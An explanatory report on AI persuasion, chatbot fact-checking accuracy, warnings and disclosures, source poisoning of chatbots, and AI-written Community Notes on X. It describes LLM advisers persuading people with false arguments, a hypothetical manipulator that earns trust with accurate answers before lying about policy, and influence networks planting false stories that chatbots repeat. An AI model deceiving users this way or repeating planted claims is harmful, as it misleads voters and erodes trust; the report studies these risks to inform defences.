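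Even when people resisted false arguments, they didn't become more suspicious of the adviser. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the LLM without feedback persuaded 81 percent of those who disagreed with it when it argued for true answers, and 48 percent when it argued for false ones. Yet people who had heard only false arguments were just as willing to follow its advice on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

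The quiz takers in the experiment by Liu and colleagues did grow warier of Claude. After confidently resisting one of its false arguments, they followed 60.5 percent of its later advice, down from 72.6 percent. Their quiz was easier, which may explain the different result. One question asked whether Alexander Hamilton was a Founding Father or a Formula One driver, so people could recognize bad advice without being told the answer.

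### What this means for political questions

People can quickly find out whether some political claims are true. If a chatbot says a polling place is open until 8 p.m. and a voter arrives at 7 to find it closed, the voter knows the chatbot was wrong. But if the chatbot says a new tariff will lower prices, the voter may have to wait a year to see whether they fall. And because prices also depend on wages, energy costs and much else, the voter may never learn whether the chatbot was right.

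A manipulator therefore risks less of its reputation by lying about the effects of policies than by lying about voting hours. It can also answer practical questions accurately to earn trust, then use that trust to make a false policy claim believable. No one has tested whether trust carries over between subjects in this way, but the third experiment by Jones and colleagues shows how persuasive an adviser with a good record can be when it finally lies. Feedback on political claims also only works if voters trust its source, and partisans may reject a verdict from a fact-checker they distrust.

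Confidence in their own answers may not reliably protect people either. Participants gave only 21 percent of their initial answers with at least 90 percent confidence, and 45 percent of those answers were wrong. In politics, two people can be equally sure of opposite factual claims. Participants who were confidently wrong about physics were still open to correction, but people may resist more when a belief is part of their political identity. Jones and colleagues did not test such beliefs, so the 17-point advantage shouldn't be assumed to apply to political identity.

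### Warnings before the conversation

If people rarely get feedback, a warning before the conversation might substitute for it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested this with 3,208 Americans. A general warning told participants that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that they sometimes make honest mistakes. It also said that someone can prompt an LLM to persuade or manipulate, and that the LLM may emphasize one side of an issue. A second, more specific warning also told them which side the AI would take.

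In the first study, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and the general warning reduced the AI's effect by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the effect by 3.2 points and the specific warning by 3.5, which was not a significant difference. Pooling both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48 percent, with an interval from 37 to 60 percent.

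The reduction in points was smaller than this may suggest. Warnings reduced movement by an average of 2.1 points, while people who saw no warning moved by about 8.4 points. That is a reduction of about a quarter rather than a half, although the averages weight the two studies differently and so aren't strictly comparable. The AI also usually argued against people's initial views, so some of the movement without a warning may have been ordinary drift toward the middle of the scale. The warnings clearly helped, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

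Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warnings also made people less willing to accept accurate arguments. People's general trust in AI did not fall detectably, but they could still have dismissed true claims in this conversation. Earlier political experiments give some reason to suspect that they did. About a fifth of the LLMs' claims in those experiments were inaccurate, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. If the same was true here, ignoring every false claim would have reduced persuasion by only about a fifth, so a reduction of one half would mean that people discounted accurate claims too. Some of this discounting may be sensible, since a one-sided selection of true facts can mislead.

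Training may have a similar side effect. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people act as a model in training by predicting words and choosing the replies that would earn the highest reward. Others watched a video about the history of AI. An AI then asked participants to donate to charity, asked them for money without giving a cause, or steered them toward a featured hotel.

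The training reduced the odds of persuasion by 42 percent. If half of people would have agreed without training, about 37 percent would agree with it. The rate fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, but the study's 274 participants were too few to estimate the effect in each one with much confidence. Among those who paid, trained participants gave more to the charity and less to the AI that named no cause. This may reflect better judgment, but the comparison leaves out everyone who refused to pay.

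A warning that weakens true and false arguments equally does not favor truth in a conversation. In the earlier example of the city's water, halving both effects would cut the health agency's advantage per conversation from 4 points to 2. But because the rumor campaign reached three times as many people, it would also cut the damage to the city's average belief from 1.2 points to 0.6. Such a warning helps the public when manipulators have the larger audience and harms it when honest advisers do.

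### Labels and disclosed instructions

The content of a warning matters. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this kind of label on 1,500 UK adults. A chatbot that used facts and evidence to promote a policy moved people by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one. Almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information.

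A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's goal and instructions, including the order to hide that goal. The effect fell to 6.3 points. These participants also rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

An honest campaign that discloses its instructions loses about half of its persuasive effect and some of its reputation, while a covert campaign can ignore a disclosure rule or lie about its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. A platform or a school can deliver a general warning, so it doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. However, people may stop paying attention to disclosures and warnings after seeing them many times, and both experiments tested only a single conversation.

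## How accurate AI fact-checkers are and how they are misled

Feedback can protect people from a misleading adviser, but they rarely get any on political questions. Many X users now turn to Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, for this feedback. They tag it under a post and ask whether the post is true, and it usually replies within seconds. According to Indicator, questions like this were the most common messages people sent Grok in its first six months on X.

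Such a fact-checker favors truth if its verdicts are usually right and if people who spread false claims can't easily corrupt them.

### From claim to verdict

In June 2026, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and every chatbot rejected the premise. To answer such a question well, a chatbot has to notice the false claim in it, search for reports, decide which ones to trust, reach a verdict and explain it. It can fail at any of these steps.

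Identifying the claim is easy when a post states it outright. In a sample of 47,899 verification requests that users sent Grok in January and February 2026, about 90 percent of those Grok answered concerned a stated claim (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*). Identifying the claim is harder when a post misleads by implication. A chatbot asked about the doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination could confirm every fact in the story without correcting the false implication that the vaccine killed him.

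The search can fail because the right page doesn't exist yet or because the chatbot doesn't find it. Language is less of an obstacle than it was. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots had found a debunking that existed only in Turkish and summarized it for him.

Meta AI misjudged its sources. The researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally, and the chatbot replied that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported it. The magazine never ran such a story, but pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated its branding.

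Grok often avoids a clear verdict. Wack and Warren found that it rated 40.0 percent of the posts it answered questions about as true, 37.9 percent as false and 20.0 percent as mixed, and declined to rate the rest. They had the AI search tool Perplexity check a sample of the mixed verdicts. Of the 167 claims Perplexity could resolve, it judged 100 accurate, so Grok may often give mixed ratings to true claims.

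The explanation matters because it lets a reader check the AI's verdict. Only 30.4 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8 percent offered no evidence. Even when an AI tool cites sources, they may not support what it says. Research from Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR, found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. Meta AI did warn that it could not confirm the story about the soldiers, but not until the sixth paragraph.

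### Grok and Perplexity on X

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots, and most were about politics, economics or current events.

The researchers compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts:

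| | Agreement with human fact-checkers |
|---|---|
| Grok on X | 54.5% |
| Perplexity on X | 57.7% |
| Another human fact-checker | 64.0% |

Both bots did significantly worse than the humans. But when the researchers used Grok through its developer interface, which lets programmers build the model into their own software, it agreed with the fact-checkers more often, and its rate of agreement no longer differed significantly from the rate among the humans.

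The public bot's lower score therefore doesn't show the best the technology could do in 2025. The bot on X has to reply quickly and in public, and *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) notes that its style is deliberately humorous. Either difference could make it less accurate, but the comparison doesn't show which one mattered.

People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true for Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier research with professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people found the same pattern.

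In principle, a partisan could pick whichever bot gives the answer they prefer. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6 percent of the posts they both checked. On 13.6 percent, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. They disagreed less sharply on the remaining third, for example when only one of them gave an intermediate rating.

### What agreement among humans can show

Some of the disagreements between Grok and the fact-checkers come from the fact-checkers' mistakes, so a score of 54.5 percent does not mean that Grok was wrong about all of the other 45.5 percent of posts.

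Suppose two fact-checkers rate 100 posts as true or false. Each is right about 80 of them, and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right about 64 posts and both be wrong about 4, so they will agree on 68. An AI that was right about all 100 posts would agree with each fact-checker on only 80. To agree with one of them more often, an AI would have to repeat some of that fact-checker's mistakes.

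Two careful fact-checkers can also disagree. One may rate the literal words of a post and the other the impression it leaves, or they may draw the line between "false" and "mostly false" in different places. The 64.0 percent is therefore a better benchmark for the bots than 100 percent.

Even this measure misses errors that the fact-checkers share. If they all misjudge a new scientific question in the same way, an AI that gets it right will lose points. The score also doesn't show how serious the disagreements are. Calling a true post "mixed" and calling it false both count as mismatches, but calling it false does more harm.

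The size of the gap is also uncertain, because Wack and Warren cite different figures from the same research. In those figures, based on 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3 percent). That is a fair record for a free answer that takes seconds, but anyone who asks only one checker, human or AI, may get a verdict that another competent checker would dispute.

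### What the verdicts do to readers

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading an AI fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that a chatbot lowered people's trust in false headlines equally well whether or not they thought it shared their political views. Grok may be an exception, since many Americans already have opinions about it and its owner, Elon Musk.

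The same research found that wrong or inconclusive AI fact-checks also changed people's trust in news. The earlier *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) concluded that AI fact-checks can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. These results fit the experiments in which quiz takers followed confident but false advice.

How much a fact-checker helps depends heavily on its accuracy. Suppose a correct verdict moves a reader 10 points toward the truth and a wrong one moves them 10 points away. A fact-checker that is right 80 percent of the time then moves readers 6 points toward the truth on average, while one that is right 60 percent of the time moves them only 2.

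Confirming true claims is a large part of fact-checking. Grok rated 51.4 percent of posts as true among the 19,042 it rated either true or false in data from early 2026. The researchers had no human verdicts for these posts, but Perplexity agreed with 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" ones in a sample of claims Perplexity could resolve. If these verdicts are roughly right, about half of the posts people doubted were accurate, and a fact-checker that only looked for falsehoods would leave those doubts uncorrected. X's Community Notes can't correct them either, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading.

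However, Bobek and colleagues studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025 and found that its replies rarely reached anyone except the user who had asked. AI has made checking a post nearly effortless, but people who believe the post without question rarely see the result.

### The PolitiFact test

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models had to predict which of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", each claim had received. This was harder than calling a post true or false, since there were more ratings to choose from and a near miss counted as an error.

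The researchers scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. Each rating gets its own F1 score, which combines how often the model was right when it gave that rating with the share of claims deserving that rating that it found. If a model rates 100 claims "False" and is right about 60 of them, but PolitiFact rated 120 claims "False", those figures are 60 percent and 50 percent, and the F1 score is about 0.55. Macro F1 is the average over all six ratings. A model that guessed at random would score about 0.17 if the ratings were equally common.

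Without outside evidence, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, so some did no better than guessing. Models that reason at length before answering gained only 0.06 on average. Web search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50 and that of the smaller GPT-4o mini by 0.35, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it. One of the two Gemini models with search linked to a web page in 14 of its more than 6,000 answers, and the other never did.

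The largest improvement came from curated evidence, a database of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. For each claim, a search program found the most similar summaries and gave them to the model. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the best setup scored 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries. The average increase was 233 percent, which is large partly because the starting scores were low.

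But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When the program retrieved six summaries, the right one was among them 98 percent of the time, so the model usually only had to recognize which summary matched the claim. This shows that LLMs can reliably reuse a professional's verdict, but not that they could have reached it from the evidence. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information rather than by reasoning, but the test supports the point about access better than the point about reasoning.

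The web-search results have a similar problem, because GPT-4o with search linked directly to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46 percent of its answers. An earlier test, *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), avoided this by removing PolitiFact's pages from the search results. According to DeVerna and colleagues, accuracy on the six-point scale in that test was low and inconsistent, even with search. But that test used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were more than three years old by the end of 2026.

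The models in the Stanford-led test are old too. Their versions date from July 2024 to March 2025, so they were about 21 to 29 months old in December 2026, and their low scores are a poor guide to current chatbots. The dependence on professional fact-checks may last longer, because even a better model can't look up a fact that nobody has published. Most of the claims in the test were also years old, and the same models could have done worse on breaking news, when no fact-check has been finished yet.

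Someone also has to choose the curated evidence, and people who distrust whoever chooses it may reject the result. The OpenAI models with search mostly cited highly credible sources, but those sources leaned left. This could reflect a bias in the models or the search, or left-leaning outlets may publish most of the reliable reporting on these claims. Curated evidence also works best for questions with one official answer, such as a registration deadline. *Voters are using AI to fact check*, from the newsletter anchorchange, describes OpenAI's plan for ChatGPT to take information about registration, deadlines and voting locations from the organization Democracy Works.

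### Newer chatbots and election questions

Several organizations tested chatbots then on the market before the US midterm elections of November 2026. From February to August 2026, the Brennan Center tried to get six chatbots to endorse false claims about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and noncitizen voting, all taken from the profiles of real election deniers. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six consistently declined, even under pressure.

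The rebuttals contained some errors. When asked whether a single bribed election worker could rig an election, Claude correctly explained why this was implausible, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. No state requires this. The mistake supported a true conclusion, but someone who notices it may doubt the rest of the answer.

Chatbots did worse on ordinary questions about voting and election news. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a test in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news.

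| Test | Published | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI | May 2026 | Election answers with at least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| ISD | September 2026 | Incomplete, unclear, inaccurate or outdated answers | 29% |
| ISD | September 2026 | Inaccurate or outdated answers only | 12% |
| ISD | September 2026 | Accurate answers that left out important information | 16% |

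Much of the variation comes from what each test counted as a failure. ISD's rate of 29 percent includes answers that were merely incomplete or unclear. Without them it falls to 12 percent, and it would rise to 45 percent if it also included accurate answers that left out something useful to a voter. Forum AI reported that 90 percent of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, so an accurate answer could fail by citing a weak source.

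A small error rate can still do harm. Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4, a day late, and a voter who relied on that answer would have missed the election. Chatbots can refute elaborate conspiracy theories and still get a date wrong, probably because many articles have debunked the same few theories for years, while voting rules differ between states, change often, and may appear only on an official page that the chatbot has to find.

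### Pictures and videos

Chatbots that could rebut a false claim in writing often accepted a fake picture of the same thing as real. In another part of the Brennan Center's study, the researchers asked AI tools for deceptive election images, video and audio. Every tool produced convincing fakes, such as a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box and an official-looking memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. The researchers then asked chatbots whether these fakes were authentic, and most got it wrong, sometimes about images they had made.

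A chatbot can check a written claim against other documents, but there may be nothing published about a picture made an hour ago. Signs of forgery within the picture become rarer as image generators improve. A more reliable method is for the generator to attach a hidden digital label that software can read. California's AI Transparency Act now requires such labels, so the Brennan Center repeated the test in October 2026. The chatbots still failed because most of them were not looking for the labels, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*.

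This should be one of the easier failures to fix, since a chatbot doesn't need better judgment to read a label. But labels can't help identify a fake from a generator that never adds them, and a forger can choose such a generator, much as a propagandist can choose a model that will argue for conspiracy theories.

Fake footage is a particular problem in the first hours of a crisis, when people most want to know what is real. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how X users turned to Grok in June 2025 as AI-generated videos of strikes and recycled footage from other wars flooded the platform. That version of Grok was about a year and a half old by December 2026, but the image tests suggest that the weakness persists in newer models.

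### Source poisoning and the Talarico video

All of these failures can happen without anyone trying to cause them, but source poisoning is deliberate. It means planting false material where chatbots will find and repeat it. The material can reach a chatbot's answers through its training data or a live web search. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda that publishes false stories mainly to influence chatbots, not human readers.

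In a video posted online on October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a man claiming to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, accused him of misconduct. The accusation was false and the video was probably AI-generated. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers, including the network analysis company Graphika, linked it to Storm-1516, a group tied to Russia and known for fake whistleblower videos.

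The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked AI tools whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The pages AI Overview cited did not mention any such accusation. In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms. Neither answered NewsGuard's request for comment.

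The video misled the chatbots partly because little reliable information about its subject existed yet, a situation researchers call a data void. Lead Stories' fact-check, *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), is dated October 21, the same day the chatbots repeated the claim. The man whose identity the video used said he was not the person in it. Until fact-checks like this appear, a chatbot that searches for the accusation finds mostly sources that repeat it.

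The wording of the question made it harder to answer well because the fake video was itself an accusation. A chatbot could say that someone had accused Talarico and be narrowly correct. A useful answer also had to say that the accuser was fake or, if the chatbot could not yet know this, that the only source was an unverified video. The Council's article recommends such warnings when information is scarce, and many search engines already give them.

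Storm-1516 may have made the video for X and benefited from the chatbots by accident. If so, a campaign aimed at people can also spread through chatbots without extra effort. The audience was probably much smaller than on X, since a voter had to ask a chatbot about Talarico at the right time. But someone who asks is paying attention, and may trust a chatbot's reply more than a post from an unknown account.

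### How often chatbots repeat planted claims

One case can't show how often this happens, but the monastery was part of a larger experiment. NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each one, they wrote a neutral question and a leading question that assumed the narrative was true, then put all 30 questions to the six most commonly used chatbots in the US. They collected the answers in mid-July 2026, so the chatbots were much newer than the systems in the PolitiFact test.

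On average, the chatbots debunked the false narrative about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it opened with a direct correction, analyzed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion, so the remaining quarter included muddled answers as well as complete failures.

NPR also compared AI with ordinary search engines, counting a failure only when the user would have found no challenge to the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than the first page of search results, while AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked the narratives most of the time, Microsoft Bing's failed most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. The same company can offer both a better and a worse way to check a rumor, and users can't always choose between them, as Google doesn't let people opt out of its summaries.

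A Google spokesperson disputed the method, saying that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and did not represent normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. The point about rare questions is fair, because the one-in-four failure rate applies only to questions about planted stories. But a fact-checker is supposed to help people who have met a false story and ask about it, so the rate matters even if few people ask.

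After NPR shared its failed queries, Microsoft stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. A company can correct a chatbot for all later users at once, which no one can do for a rumor passed between friends. But correcting individual answers helps only with false stories that someone has already identified.

In a working paper cited by NPR, Morgan Wack found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that models may do much better on such questions once their training data includes fact-checking articles. Manipulators therefore have the greatest advantage in the first hours after a false claim appears. After that, a single good fact-check can improve many answers, provided someone pays a person to write it.

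Publishing a fact-check doesn't always stop chatbots from giving misinformation. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims before and after publishing its own articles on them, and several models gave it misinformation both times. Caulfield suggests that users ask the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, because the second answer is usually better. This takes almost no effort, but it only helps users who already suspect that the first answer may be wrong.

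The language of the question can also change the answer. NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated pro-China false claims 33 percent of the time when asked in Mandarin and 24 percent in English. A study in *Nature*, described by NPR, found that models gave more favorable answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English, with a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. A government that controls most of what people publish in its language can influence chatbots without planting stories for them to find.

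## AI-written Community Notes and the human vote on them

A Community Note appears under a post for everyone who sees the post later, unlike a chatbot's reply. Since September 2025, X has let automated accounts, called AI note writers, propose these notes but not publish them. Human contributors rate each note, and a scoring rule called the bridging algorithm determines from their ratings whether X shows it.

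Cheap AI writing gives the public more good corrections if human raters can recognize which notes are accurate. But if raters mostly respond to a balanced tone and respectable links, AI can supply those for a wrong note too.

### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

A majority vote would let whichever side has more raters choose the notes. When the program was still a pilot called Birdwatch, a note needed 84 percent of its ratings to be favorable, which a large one-sided group could still supply. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the rule that replaced this one. It predicts how each person will rate each note:

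predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The rater term is higher for people who rate generously. The viewpoints are numbers that the algorithm calculates from past ratings, without data on anyone's party. It gives similar numbers to people who tend to like the same notes. In practice, left-leaning raters mostly get negative numbers and right-leaning raters positive ones. When a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint have the same sign, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating.

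The note term is the approval that remains after accounting for how generous raters are and how much they share the note's viewpoint. X uses this term as the note's score and shows the note if the score is high enough.

In an invented example, ninety left-leaning raters (viewpoint −1) and ten right-leaning raters (viewpoint +1) rate two notes. The overall mean is 0.35, all raters are equally generous, and a note needs a score of 0.40 to pass.

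| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Overall approval | 90% | 80% |
| Note viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note term (score) | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown |

The algorithm chooses the values that best fit the ratings. For Note A, a viewpoint of −0.5 and a score of 0.15 fit perfectly. They predict ratings of 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.5 = 1 from the left and 0.35 + 0.15 − 0.5 = 0 from the right. For Note B, both groups average 0.8, so viewpoint makes no difference and the score is 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45. The old 84 percent rule would have shown Note A and rejected Note B.

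A note with few ratings gets a lower score than its approval alone would earn. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, describe the score as the sum of the adjusted ratings divided by the number of ratings plus a constant. Each rating is adjusted by subtracting the overall mean, the rater's generosity and the effect of viewpoint. Note B's adjusted ratings average 0.45. If the constant is 1, five such ratings give a score of 2.25 / 6 = 0.375, which is too low, while ten give 4.5 / 11 = 0.41, which is enough.

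The constant stops a few lucky ratings from getting a bad note shown to the public, but it also keeps a good note hidden if hardly anyone rates it. X's Community Notes team reports that notes generally need at least ten ratings before X shows them (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, 2026).

### AI and human notes on the same posts

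For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026, using posts that users had flagged. A version of Grok searched the web and X for evidence, then OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note. It declined to write one for 29.0 percent of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and for another 6.9 percent because there was too little evidence.

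The writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. X labels AI notes, so raters could see which ones they were. Raters of every viewpoint still liked them better on average:

| Average share of "helpful" ratings | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral raters | 89.6% | 76.8% |
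| Right-leaning raters | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Yet X showed only 13.07 percent of the AI notes, compared with 18.02 percent of the human ones, partly because the AI notes arrived later. Human contributors could write a note as soon as they saw a post, while the AI had to wait until enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came first. The median AI note got 22 ratings and the median human note got 51, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

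The difference disappeared when Li and Bakker looked only at notes with at least 30 ratings. X showed 27.9 percent of those AI notes and 27.0 percent of the human ones. The difference also nearly disappeared among notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, although few notes were that close in time.

Direct comparisons suggest that raters found this AI writer's notes about as good as human notes on the same posts, or slightly better. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them equal ratings 71 percent of the time. When their ratings differed, they preferred the AI note 54.4 percent of the time. But the AI note had the higher official score only 46.4 percent of the time when every post was given equal weight, with an interval from 42.8 to 50.1.

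The AI did best on health claims and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find. It had little or no advantage on AI-generated content, a weakness it shares with the chatbots that failed to recognize fake election pictures. It also sometimes corrected jokes. When raters gave an AI note less than full approval, 36.6 percent said it was not needed, compared with 25.7 percent for human notes.

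### Which notes to count

A much larger comparison, the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, appears to favor AI more strongly. It covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 written by 24 AI accounts. Among notes that received a final status of helpful or not helpful, 88.8 percent of AI notes and 68.5 percent of human notes were rated helpful.

Li and Bakker's data give a similar result when only notes with a verdict are counted. Of their AI notes, 211 ended up rated helpful and about 18 not helpful, a success rate of 92 percent. For human notes, the counts were 240 and about 55, or 81 percent. Humans do better than AI in the same data if notes without a verdict are also counted.

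| Share of notes rated helpful | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on the same posts, all notes | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Notes on the same posts, verdicts only | 92% | 81% |
| Notes across X, all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Notes across X, verdicts only | 88.8% | 68.5% |

Counting only verdicts leaves out many notes that failed to win over both sides, which is the failure the bridging algorithm is meant to catch. X's filter holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply by viewpoint and leaves them marked as needing more ratings. Some notes without a verdict had plenty of ratings, mostly favorable, so a lack of raters doesn't explain every missing verdict.

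The two sources also disagree when all notes are counted, with AI far ahead of humans in R Street's figure and behind them in Li and Bakker's study. This is probably because they use different human notes. R Street's figure covers everything people wrote, including notes on obscure posts and cryptocurrency spam, while AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned. Human notes on the posts in Li and Bakker's study succeeded twice as often as those across X.

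Another 17.6 percent of the human notes in R Street's data said the post was not misleading, and X doesn't display such notes. Without them, the human success rate would be at most about 10.8 percent, still well below the AI's 18.0 percent. Much of the remaining gap could come from AI writers getting better posts to work on.

The same caution applies to R Street's efficiency figures. Raters gave 304 ratings for every AI note that X showed and 908 for every human note it showed. But human contributors would probably also have needed fewer ratings for each note shown if they had worked only on posts that many users had flagged.

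### The growing share of notes by AI

AI's share of all proposed notes rose from 0.2 percent in September 2025 to 12.7 percent in March 2026, according to R Street. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May. Between June 2 and June 29, X's own AI program, the Community Writer, wrote 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of those that raters found helpful enough to show, according to Miller and colleagues. The program runs through several accounts, so some of the eight that Indicator counted may belong to it.

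The Community Writer starts with posts that users have questioned by requesting a note or asking Grok whether the post is true. One model estimates whether a note on each post could win approval. Two versions of Grok then research the post and draft notes, and other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. After submitting a note, the program checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it looks likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

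Few of the posts the program considers end up with an approved note. The largest list it worked from in June contained 682,889 posts, and the program's first filter kept 116,649. The program drafted notes for 76,787 posts and submitted notes on 8,981, and raters approved notes on 946.

X's rules encourage this selectiveness by basing a writer's daily limit on its hit rate, which is the number of its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by its total notes. A writer with a hit rate of 10 percent can submit 50 notes a day, while one with 20 percent can submit 500.

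Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. Among posts with a helpful note, 42 percent had no human note, which they interpret as a sign that people who saw the AI note felt no need to write another. Some of those people might have written their own if the AI had not already written one.

A rough calculation suggests that most, but not all, of the AI's notes add to the total rather than replace notes by other writers. The number of helpful notes per day rose by 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026, so X now shows 186 for every 100 it showed a year earlier. If the Community Writer still had its June share of 52 percent in September, it wrote about 97 of the 186, and everyone else wrote 89. Some of those 89 came from other AI writers, so people were writing fewer helpful notes than before.

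Indicator objects that X created Community Notes to bring in a wider range of voices but has now handed the work to a few bots and their operators. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, replied that the growing number of AI notes shows that people clearly value them. That growth is evidence that raters approve of the notes, but it doesn't address who chooses which posts get them.

The operator of an AI note writer can't force a note past the raters, but it can leave a subject uncovered, even unintentionally. The Community Writer's first filter drops posts where a note seems unlikely to win approval, and these could include the false claims that split the public most sharply. In June, the posts on its largest list accounted for 73.4 percent of the helpful notes people wrote, but the posts left after filtering accounted for only 55.8 percent. Human contributors wrote notes on the dropped posts,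 so the gap did no harm in those cases, but it would matter more if people wrote fewer notes.

X has released the Community Writer's code and prompts, so outsiders can check them for instructions to avoid a topic or favor a party. A bias that the custom version of Grok learned in training would be harder to spot. If one program writes half of the notes, a single blind spot can affect corrections across the whole platform.

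### The shortage of raters

R Street's figures imply that about 80 percent of AI notes and 87 percent of human notes never got a verdict. AI can write notes with almost no human effort, but volunteers still have to rate them, so each additional note leaves less time for the others.

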